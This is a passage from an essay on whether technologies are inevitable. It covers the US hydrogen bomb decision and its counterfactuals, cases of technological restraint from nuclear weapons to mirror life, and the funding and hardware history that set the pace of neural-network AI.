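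Six members, including Oppenheimer, signed a statement that a hydrogen bomb "should never be produced". They wrote that using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that it "might become a weapon of genocide". They argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that if Soviet forces ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. They also argued that the United States could set an example of restraint by refusing to build it.

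Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate statement that called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they tied American restraint to an invitation to other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States could probably detect a test from a distance.

The committee also doubted the bomb's military value. It expected a hydrogen bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb to destroy only 20 to 100 times the area, which fits a rule of thumb that the area destroyed grows with energy to the power of two-thirds. It could not tell whether a hydrogen bomb would do more damage per dollar than several atomic bombs.

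### The decision to go ahead

Strauss's allies included the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. They argued mainly that the Soviet Union would get the bomb sooner or later, so the United States would be accepting inferiority if it refused to build one. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Harry Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb when the United States did not.

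The final meeting, on 31 January 1950, lasted seven minutes, according to a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser. Truman reportedly asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when everyone nodded, he said that in that case "we have no choice". He directed the commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

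By then Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) argues that his confession influenced the March order, because Americans feared he had given away the secret of the hydrogen bomb. But the design he knew about did not work. Within months of Truman's decision, calculations showed that it would need enormous amounts of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, and would probably fizzle even with them. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, later said they could have done these calculations earlier. If they had, Teller would have had to ask Truman for a crash programme without a plausible design.

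### A "technically sweet" design

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a new approach that worked. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" and doubted that his committee would have written in the same tone if it had known about the 1951 design.

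The committee had said that its conclusion rested largely on technical grounds, so a better design removed part of its case. But the moral objections did not depend on the design, and a bomb that worked made them more pressing. Oppenheimer also had a reason to play down the moral objections, because his opposition to the bomb was one of the charges against him. In the extracts in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he denied that this opposition had been "unqualified and permanent", which is hard to reconcile with the statement he had signed. In 1952, when the better design already existed, he was still among those who wanted to postpone the first test.

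The new design's technical appeal cannot explain Truman's decision, which came a year earlier. Teller and Strauss had campaigned for the bomb when nobody knew how to build it. The design probably made it easier for reluctant scientists to join a programme the government had already chosen, and harder to argue that the programme was a waste of money.

### The tests of 1949–1955

Most of the figures below come from York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and Wellerstein and Geist's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2017). A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.

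| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1949 | Soviet Union | Joe-1 | about 20 kilotons | Atomic bomb |
| May 1951 | United States | George | 225 kilotons | Atomic bomb that ignited a small amount of fusion fuel |
| May 1951 | United States | Item | 46 kilotons | Boosted atomic bomb |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | Hydrogen bomb, too heavy to use as a weapon |
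| 16 November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Atomic bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe-4 | 400 kilotons | Partly fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb suitable for delivery by aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | Hydrogen bomb dropped from the air |

Joe-4 caused alarm because Soviet leaders called it a hydrogen bomb and an aircraft could carry it. But about 80% of its energy came from fission, and its design could not be scaled up indefinitely, so American experts usually date the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1955, three years after Mike.

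### York's two timelines

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, asked in 1975 what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and tested Joe-4 on schedule. By then the United States would already have had King, a slightly more powerful bomb, so it would not have fallen behind. It would have detected the fusion in Joe-4 and started a crash programme of its own.

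The real programme took about 32 months from the March 1950 order to the Mike test. At the same pace, a programme begun in August 1953 would have reached a similar test in April 1956. York thought it could have been up to seven months faster, because computers had improved, the boosted bomb would have provided experimental data, and a Soviet test would have broadened political support.

In *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, Wellerstein (2012) compared York's alternative histories with the actual one. The alternatives differ from each other only in the date of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb.

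| Timeline | First American hydrogen bomb test | First Soviet hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the most probable alternative history, the United States waits and still gets the hydrogen bomb first. In the worst, it gets the bomb between two months before and five months after the Soviet Union.

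A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because building a large stockpile usually takes several years after a successful prototype. In 1955 the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had 200, and American bombers had bases close to Soviet territory. By the two-thirds rule, RDS-37 at its tested yield would have destroyed only about twice the area King could. The committee had already argued in 1949 that the United States could retaliate effectively with atomic bombs, so the case for waiting did not depend on knowing when the Soviet tests would come.

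Bundy finds York persuasive on the technical question but not on the political one. He thinks any president who had refused to build the bomb and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered severe political damage. Waiting could therefore have badly hurt Truman even if it was safe for the country.

### Would the 1951 idea have come anyway?

Wellerstein largely accepts that waiting would not have been disastrous, but he doubts that we can so freely assume different dates for the events. Teller and Ulam had their idea while working within a crash programme, and without the programme they might have had the idea later or not at all. He also leaves open whether the programme sped up development.

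Bethe wrote in a secret 1952 history that the design "came about by a series of accidents", and that none of the steps was obvious. He thought the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to give up. If he was right, the crash programme mattered because it kept people working after the original plan had failed.

*Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (Goncharov, 1997) gives a more mixed account. Ulam's part of the idea came from his work on improving atomic bombs, which the committee wanted to expand, while Teller's drew on preparations for the George test, which the government had planned as a response to Joe-1. Without the crash programme, Ulam might well still have had his insight, but Teller would have had less to combine it with.

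If the Americans had been less lucky, and a programme begun in August 1953 had needed the full five years that the committee allowed, their first test would have come in August 1958. In York's worst case, the Soviet Union would then have been almost three years ahead. But the Soviet bomb would probably have helped the Americans catch up. According to Hirsch and Mathews, British scientists learned the key to the design by analysing debris from the 1955 Soviet test.

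### What the Mike test gave away

York expected a Soviet delay without Mike because Soviet scientists would have lacked a powerful stimulus: they learned from the test that a much bigger explosion was possible and that there was probably a new way to produce one. As with Hiroshima, a rival who sees proof that something can be done learns that the search is worth the money. York added that the fallout might have contained clues to the design. Hirsch and Mathews developed the claim about fallout, and Bethe told them that three years was about how long he would have expected Soviet scientists to need to study the debris and build their own bomb.

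Soviet records released since then count against the fallout theory. Wellerstein and Geist found nothing in them to suggest that Soviet scientists had any insight into the American design. Even after the Soviets had their own design, they were not sure that American bombs worked the same way. The idea first appears in a Soviet memo of January 1954, 14 months after Mike, and seems to have grown out of work on Joe-4. Bethe had written that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project took a similar course. The project did so, apparently without copying, which suggests that the idea was probably less accidental than he believed.

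These records do not rule out that Mike encouraged Soviet scientists to keep looking, but the scientists had other reasons to do so. The American Institute of Physics (1996) reports that they reached the idea after concluding that their version of the original American design was a dead end. They were also struggling to make Joe-4 bigger. By August 1955 they had an enlarged version ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. Soviet leaders put it aside only because RDS-37 promised more power from about a quarter of the nuclear material.

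York did not know about this bomb. If it had worked, the Soviet Union could have had an expensive megaton weapon in 1955 without the 1951 idea and without any help from the Mike test. His "most probable" timeline therefore seems to overestimate the Soviet delay, and his worst case seems closer to what would have happened.

The Soviet effort was also well under way before Truman's decision. Intelligence about American work began to arrive in 1945, a group of theorists started work in June 1946, and by 1949 Soviet scientists had described the main features of Joe-4. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) reports that a Soviet government committee discussed speeding up the work within four days of Truman's announcement, and that a formal resolution followed on 26 February. The announcement may have made an existing project more urgent.

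### A ban on testing

If the United States alone had held back, the hydrogen bomb would probably only have been delayed. In both of York's alternative scenarios, the world's first hydrogen bomb arrives about three years later than it did, and the United States and the Soviet Union each have one by the end of 1958. Even the work the committee recommended would have made the bomb easier to develop, since York thought research on boosted bombs would very probably have led to the same ideas eventually.

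Preventing the hydrogen bomb would have required the Soviet Union to stop too. York thought a delay might have lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, and that they might have reached an agreement because they were more interested in arms control than their predecessors. He put the odds at much less than even.

Bundy argues that Truman could have tried earlier, by offering Stalin a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. Neither country could be confident in such a weapon without testing it, and each could detect a large test without sending inspectors, so cheating would have been much easier to discover than in most arms races. The ban would also have answered the objection that the United States could not safely hold back alone, because it would have been free to test if the Soviets did. The ban would have had to allow a limited amount of fusion in tests, or the United States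 would have had to give up its boosted bomb.

Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing this, but nobody asked them to elaborate, and the officials advising Truman did not study it. Almost everyone who knew about the debate had sworn to keep it secret, and Truman wanted to decide before the public could join in. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have accepted. Neither government ever raised the possibility with the other, so historians have no reply from Stalin to judge by.

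Such a ban would have been far harder to agree on after the first successful test. Vannevar Bush saw this in early 1952 and asked the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, to have the Mike test postponed. Acheson would not try to change the plan, and the test went ahead on 1 November, three days before the presidential election.

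## Technologies that were abandoned, banned or delayed

No government tried to stop the hydrogen bomb by agreement, so its history doesn't show whether a ban could have worked. Governments and scientists did hold back from some other technologies. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) surveys possible cases, including radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped, a Soviet plan for an early internet, and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. Maas also reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from rational self-interest.

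AI Impacts, a research group, uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. A company that cancels a profitable reactor to protect strangers qualifies, but not one that cancels a reactor because it would lose money. The definition therefore distinguishes cases where people resisted a strong incentive from cases where the incentive was weak to begin with. It is hard to apply to governments, though, because a country that gives up reactors for fear of an accident is mostly protecting its own citizens.

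### Missing cases and false ones

Technologies that nobody built leave few records, and a rejected proposal may survive only in an archive. Historians write about the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, so Maas thinks his survey may undercount abandoned technologies. He adds that people tend to assume in hindsight that such a technology would never have worked, even if officials stopped it for other reasons.

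Projects dropped because they were useless or too expensive are weak evidence about whether a government can resist a technology it still wants. Maas's list includes Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States launched the needles in 1963, then lost interest because communications satellites did the job better. It also spent about 15 years trying to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft, and gave up in 1961, when long-range missiles had removed much of the need for one. Maas accepts that cost and redundancy explain some of his cases.

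The two biases can operate at the same time. Suppose that governments have held back from 20 technologies, but historians have records of only five. Historians also count five projects that officials in fact dropped as useless. Their list then contains ten cases, half the true number, and half of those are wrong. Even a perfect list would not give a success rate, because it would leave out the attempts at restraint that failed. Ogburn and Thomas's list of multiple discoveries had a similar gap.

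### Nuclear weapons programmes

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. If Maas's count is right, roughly three-quarters of all nuclear weapons programmes did not lead to an arsenal that still exists. The countries that stopped had different reasons for giving up a powerful deterrent.

Sweden began work on a nuclear bomb after the Second World War and gave up the option when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. A bomb would have taken money from its aircraft and other conventional forces, and the public had turned against the idea. Sweden was officially neutral, but many of its officials expected American help against a Soviet attack. Sweden has kept to the decision for 58 years, and it joined NATO in 2024.

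South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, as the United States was withdrawing about 20,000 troops from the country. American officials threatened to reconsider the whole alliance, and by 1976 South Korea had cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. It has gone 50 years without nuclear weapons, although most South Koreans now say in polls that they want them.

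South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. It had six when it decided to stop in 1989. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the government wanted to end its international isolation. It may also have wanted to keep the bombs from a future black-majority government. Argentina and Brazil had each worried about the other's nuclear research, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's facilities.

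Ukraine is the most discouraging example of a country giving up nuclear weapons. It inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union and sent the last of them to Russia in 1996, after Russia, Britain and the United States had promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine did not give up a working deterrent, because Moscow had kept the launch codes and Ukraine never had full control of the warheads. But other governments may conclude that written assurances protect a country less well than nuclear weapons do.

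### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. The decision was partly in the country's own interest. The armed forces lost little, because the weapons were unpredictable and the United States could already threaten an attacker with nuclear retaliation. Nixon's advisers also worried that continued American work would encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction. An international treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972.

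The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it, many of them at institutes that were officially civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

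The treaty had no inspectors, and a biological laboratory is much easier to disguise than a missile site. Former Soviet officials have said they assumed the United States had only pretended to give up its biological weapons programme. If so, the Soviet Union was competing with a programme that no longer existed, much as the United States had raced to close a missile gap that was not real.

The United States has refrained from developing biological weapons for 57 years, and no country now openly has a programme to do so. But in 2024 the US government still assessed that Russia and North Korea had secret programmes, though Russia denies having one. The ban has made these weapons disreputable and probably keeps many states from seeking them, but it provides no reliable way to check whether the others comply.

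### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Many people expected cloned babies to follow. Karpf recounts in *the myth of technological inevitability* how *WIRED* argued from 1997 to 2002 that human cloning was the future and that people should get used to it. One of its contributors, Microsoft's chief technology officer, compared fear of clones to racism.

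Twenty-nine years after the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby. Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it. The objections were both moral and about safety. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried human cloning with similar odds would risk many miscarriages and unhealthy children.

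Demand for reproductive cloning was also weak. Most people who want children can have them in other ways, including IVF and donated eggs or sperm, and a clone would not be a copy of its parent's personality. Medical researchers were more interested in cloned embryos, as a source of stem cells that would match a patient. In 2006 and 2007, scientists learned to make similar cells from ordinary adult cells. This removed much of the reason for research on cloning embryos, which would also have made reproductive cloning easier.

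A taboo alone might not have been enough. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although scientists widely agreed that this was premature. A court later sent him to prison for three years. A single laboratory could break the norm because it had the means and a leader who expected to become famous.

### Nuclear power

Countries that reject nuclear power give up benefits that economists can estimate. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites a study of Germany, which decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The study estimates that closing about half of them raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused climate damage worth another $1.8 billion a year. Air pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced them killed an extra 1,100 people a year. The closures also reduced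 nuclear waste and accident risk, but this benefit was worth only about $0.2 billion a year. Germany shut its last reactors in April 2023.

Italy has gone without nuclear power for much longer. Voters turned against it in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its four plants by 1990. A later government called this a mistake that had cost over €50 billion and planned new reactors, but in 2011, soon after Fukushima, 94% of voters rejected the plan. Austria, Denmark and Ireland have banned nuclear power.

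All these countries could instead burn coal or gas, build wind turbines, or buy electricity from abroad. Italy still gets some of the benefits of nuclear power because it imports electricity from France, which generates about 70% of its electricity in reactors. These cases are evidence that a country can refuse to use a technology that others have already developed. They are weaker evidence that technological development is not inevitable, which is the conclusion AI Impacts draws from them.

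The United States made new nuclear plants extremely expensive without banning them. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, largely because safety rules became stricter and sometimes changed during construction. AI Impacts estimates that if regulation had kept costs down, moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year, not counting health and climate benefits. It could not establish whether opponents had deliberately used regulation to stop the industry. Cases like this make it harder to tell restraint from ordinary economics, because a company that cancels a reactor over its cost may be responding to a price that other people's fears have raised.

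Countries can also reverse decisions to phase out nuclear power. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law, in the same week that Taiwan closed its last reactor. Later that year Italy's government approved a bill to allow nuclear power again.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to transfer genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered microbe might escape and make people ill. In 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and in February 1975 geneticists met at Asilomar in California to work out rules for the rest. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 that matched safety precautions to the estimated risk, as Stephen Ornes (2026) recounts in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

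The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the meeting was "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and by Campos's account the scientists started drafting guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability. So the scientists were motivated by fear for their own careers and laboratories as well as by concern for the public.

The Asilomar pause required biologists to give up very little, since most could continue with experiments that seemed less risky and everyone expected the suspended work to resume. Scientists competing to make discoveries first could also accept it more easily because nobody was supposed to get ahead in the meantime. No disaster followed, and the authorities began to relax the rules in the late 1970s. American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria in 1982. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists accepted a short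 delay to make a technology safer, but not that they would have given it up if the danger had turned out to be real.

### Mirror life

Mirror life would consist of organisms made from mirror images of the molecules found in all known living things. It does not exist, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years. Many scientists fear that mirror bacteria could evade the natural defences of people, animals and plants, and spread uncontrollably.

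Curiosity drove the early work on mirror bacteria. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the National Science Foundation, and making these bacteria became one of their favourites. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Zimmer (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool". Scientists also hoped to use the bacteria to make long-lasting drugs. Public agencies in the United States, China and Europe funded research towards creating them. But nobody at the 2019 meeting specialized in immunology or infectious disease, according to Ornes.

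Scientists then changed their minds about mirror bacteria before anyone had built them. In 2022, Kevin Esvelt of MIT took his concerns to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted other experts and could not find a convincing flaw in Esvelt's reasoning. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists published a warning against creating mirror bacteria. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they included Adamala and other recipients of a $3 million grant awarded in 2019 to design and build mirror cells.

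Not making mirror bacteria seems to mean losing few benefits. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) argue in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that the clearest use of mirror bacteria would be to make mirror molecules for medicines, which chemists can already make without a living organism. They contrast mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which existed before governments tried to control them and gave their owners a strategic advantage. A mirror bacterium that spread everywhere would harm its creator too. In the terms of the earlier games, a government that believes the warning does better by not making one, whatever its rivals do.

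Preventing the creation of mirror life depends on governments believing that it is dangerous. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that some people might create it anyway because they reject the science, think they can contain the organism, or imagine that it would make a controllable weapon. They want the United States to work with China and to promise not to create mirror life even if it suspects that somebody else is trying. Otherwise, American suspicion could start a race to create it.

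Not all scientists accept the warning. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and that a broad moratorium could hold back useful medical research. In the Scientific American article *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas said that mirror bacteria would compete poorly and probably not survive well. The most direct way to test this would be to make mirror bacteria, which the scientists who issued the warning want to prevent.

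By late 2026, restraint on mirror-life research still depended mainly on scientists and their funders. UNESCO had recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Sloan Foundation and other funders had refused to fund work leading to mirror microbes. RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* reported in July that governments had not yet set out policy responses. A Carnegie Endowment for International Peace working group, whose co-chairs include the heads of the European Research Council and a Chinese research institute, was preparing recommendations.

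Funders have real power over this work because it would be expensive. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that an investment of $500 million to $1 billion might allow mirror bacteria to be created sooner. That is at least 5,000 times what the horsepox virus cost, so a small group could not easily proceed alone. But the cost may fall, because research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells continues for good reasons and, as in Bostrom's sandbox, each advance makes the last step easier. According to Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, the scientists warned in their technical report that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life by default. Nobody can yet build the organism, so nobody has had to decide against building it while able to.

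### What was missing in each case

The table compares the cases by the driver that was weak or that somebody removed. Durations run to 2026.

| Technology | Driver that was weak or removed | Main substitute | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, in states that gave them up | Rivalry, which allies, agreements or the end of a threat made less pressing | Alliances and conventional forces | 30 years in Ukraine, 58 in Sweden |
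| Biological weapons, in the United States | Military demand | Nuclear weapons | 57 years |
| Human reproductive cloning | Demand from parents and, later, from medical researchers | IVF, donated eggs and sperm, other stem cells | 29 years |
| Nuclear power, in Germany and Italy | Demand, which governments and voters removed | Fossil fuels, renewables and imports | 3 years in Germany, 36 in Italy |
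| Recombinant DNA | Competition for priority, briefly | Less risky experiments | Under two years for most of the paused work |
| Mirror life | Demand and, since 2024, research funding | Chemical synthesis | 2 years, before anyone could build it |

People did not hold back any of these technologies for decades while demand, curiosity and rivalry all strongly favored developing it. Recombinant DNA came closest to having all three, since it promised new medicines and fascinated scientists, and the pause on it was the shortest.

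### Does restraint need a substitute?

Barnett and colleagues claim in the Mechanize essay that bans fail when a technology offers large, quick advantages that nothing else can provide. Most of these cases can't test that claim because the technology lacked at least one of those features. Cloning offered no quick advantage, and nuclear power had plenty of substitutes. Nuclear weapons are the best test because they can change a country's security as soon as it has them.

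The countries that gave up nuclear weapons seem to contradict the claim. A defender could answer that an alliance can substitute for a bomb, because American protection already provides much of the same deterrence. South Korea is good evidence for this. Its interest in a bomb grew when American protection seemed to be weakening, and it backed down when it risked losing that protection altogether.

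Alliances do not explain every case. Britain and France had American protection but built nuclear weapons anyway, partly because they doubted that it would hold in a crisis. South Africa had no such protection and disarmed when it felt less threatened. Argentina and Brazil had to find a way to trust each other. The countries that gave up the bomb or stopped pursuing it had all come to need it less, in several cases because of deliberate diplomacy. If a treaty or a troop deployment can replace a weapon, then whether a technology is replaceable is partly a political choice, and the claim about replaceability is a much weaker argument for inevitability.

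The claim could also become impossible to refute, because someone determined to defend it can find a substitute for any successfully banned technology after the fact. A fair test would require deciding which technologies are irreplaceable before knowing what happened to them.

The evidence for this claim is still substantial. Nine states have nuclear weapons despite decades of pressure, and no country that built its own has given them up while it faced a nuclear-armed enemy. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits the claim badly, though people often cite it as support. The Soviet Union broke the ban even though its thousands of nuclear weapons could have served the same purpose, as American ones did for the United States. A substitute makes restraint easier but does not guarantee it, particularly where cheating is hard to detect.

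The states that renounced nuclear weapons limited how many countries have them, but did not prevent the weapon from being developed. Suppose that each of 35 countries independently has a 75% chance of giving up its programme. Most will do so, but the chance that all of them will is about one in 24,000. Even if each has a 99% chance, there is a 30% chance that at least one will go ahead. Restraint by most countries can greatly reduce the danger from a weapon whose harm grows with the number of owners, but it helps much less with something like mirror life, where one creator might be enough to cause the harm.

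### How much a few decades can prove

Thirty years without a technology is weaker evidence that it has been prevented for good than it sounds. At a constant arrival rate of 0.02 per year, a technology would have a 55% chance of not appearing within 30 years, but an 86% chance of appearing within a century. Even at a rate of 0.10, it would fail to appear within 30 years about 5% of the time. The record on human cloning is therefore compatible with anything from near-permanent prevention to a delay that happens to have lasted a generation.

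It would take about 6,000 years without the technology appearing to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is as low as 0.0005, the level that prevention for a century requires. Combining many cases would shorten the wait, but only if somebody had chosen them before knowing how they turned out. Maas's cases don't meet that condition, because he chose them for having been delayed or abandoned.

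The reasons for restraint are a better guide to whether it will continue than how long it has lasted. The safety objection to human cloning would weaken if scientists could clone monkeys reliably, and Chinese researchers have cloned a few since 2018. South Korea's restraint on nuclear weapons depends on whether its people still trust the United States to defend them. Italians have rejected nuclear power in two referendums, but they might vote differently in a third held long after the last accident.

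## What has set the pace of AI

Neural networks had few customers for decades, and then companies began spending more on them than governments had spent on almost any weapon. A neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the program gives useful answers. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now uses neural networks.

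### Decades without much of a market

Researchers had most of the necessary methods long before anyone could sell the results. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker dates backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each connection in a neural network, to 1963, and says others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, a design that suits images, appeared in 1982, and researchers paired them with backpropagation in 1989. The rest of the field took about three decades to accept that deep networks, which have many layers of units, were promising.

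This early work was supply-push with very little demand behind it, and progress was slow, although banks did use a neural network from Bell Labs to read cheques in the 1990s. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down rules for the machine to follow. Those who persisted with neural networks, such as Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, did so largely because they thought the brain showed that the approach could work.

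The main obstacle was hardware. Training a network means multiplying large tables of numbers, which involves a huge number of simple calculations that can be done at the same time. Ordinary processors do only a few at once and lose time fetching data from memory. Engineers built some specialized chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and there was no consumer market to fund that work.

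Video games provided that market. Graphics chips do the same simple calculation for many points on a screen at once, and in the 2000s researchers found that these chips could also train neural networks. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students used two gaming chips to train a network that won the ImageNet competition, in which programs identify objects in photographs. The network got about 15% of the images wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Google hired Hinton the following year.

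### Did chance delay neural networks?

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for a long time. If she is right, the delay was partly bad luck, because a different market might have paid for suitable chips sooner. Alternatively, computing power may have been too scarce, whatever kind of chip people had built.

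A rough calculation supports the view that computing power was too scarce during the earlier part of the delay. The 2012 network took roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations to train. A mid-1990s desktop computer performing 20 million operations a second would have needed about 800 years. The world's fastest supercomputer in June 1993 performed about 60 billion a second and could in principle have finished in just over three months, but Los Alamos owned it and used it for other work. Researchers also lacked the data, since ImageNet dates from 2009 and relied on photographs that people had put on the web.

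Chance probably mattered more after 2000. Suppose, for illustration, that graphics chips gave researchers 30 times as much useful computing per dollar as ordinary processors, and that ordinary processors doubled in performance every two years. Without video games, ordinary processors would have taken about ten years to catch up, so the 2012 result might have come in the early 2020s. The wait would have been longer if we account for the fact that ordinary processors were improving more slowly by then. Hooker herself says it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

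In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues use GPT-4 as a later test. They infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Bad luck can therefore explain a delay of at most about two years. But by 2020 Nvidia was already designing chips for neural networks, because doing so had become profitable. The short gap shows how fast a well-funded field uses new hardware, but it is weak evidence about the decades when the field had no money.

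The lottery may now favour neural networks over their rivals. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned to the Transformer, the design behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect designs that might prove better. This resembles the early lead in Arthur's model. Hooker describes an unusual type of image network that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialized chips most researchers used. Researchers also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that when they write software for an uncommon kind of chip, they give manufacturers a reason to make more of them. Hardware therefore seems to have changed the date of the neural-network breakthrough by up to about a decade, and it may still be shaping the form of AI.

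### Laboratories founded to keep others from leading

After 2012 some people began to worry about which company would build advanced AI first. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of a start-up investment firm, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has justified its work with a similar argument, that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be among the leaders.

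Statements like these also help a company recruit staff and raise money, so they are imperfect evidence of motive. Altman's email is better evidence than most because it was private until Musk sued OpenAI. It also shows how believing that AI is inevitable can speed up its development. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to build it first. Each laboratory founded for this reason adds to the pressure on the others by giving them another rival.

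A laboratory that wants to influence AI by leading the field has to keep up with its competitors. *The Checklist*, a plan for safety work at Anthropic, argues that this work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology", and lists failing to get enough computing power as a danger. Keeping up is expensive. OpenAI began as a non-profit, but in 2019 it created a company that could take outside investment, and Microsoft put in $1 billion.

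### ChatGPT and the demand for chips

Two things made AI look like a much better investment. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and other researchers found that language models improve very predictably with more computing power. In their data, ten times as much computing power reduced a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 11%. In the drug example's terms, this raised q, the chance that a larger investment would produce a better model. Investors did not know V, the value of success, until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and millions of people started using it within days. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

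ChatGPT also intensified the rivalry. Google had shown a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but, out of caution, had not released it to the general public. Less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced a competing product based on LaMDA.

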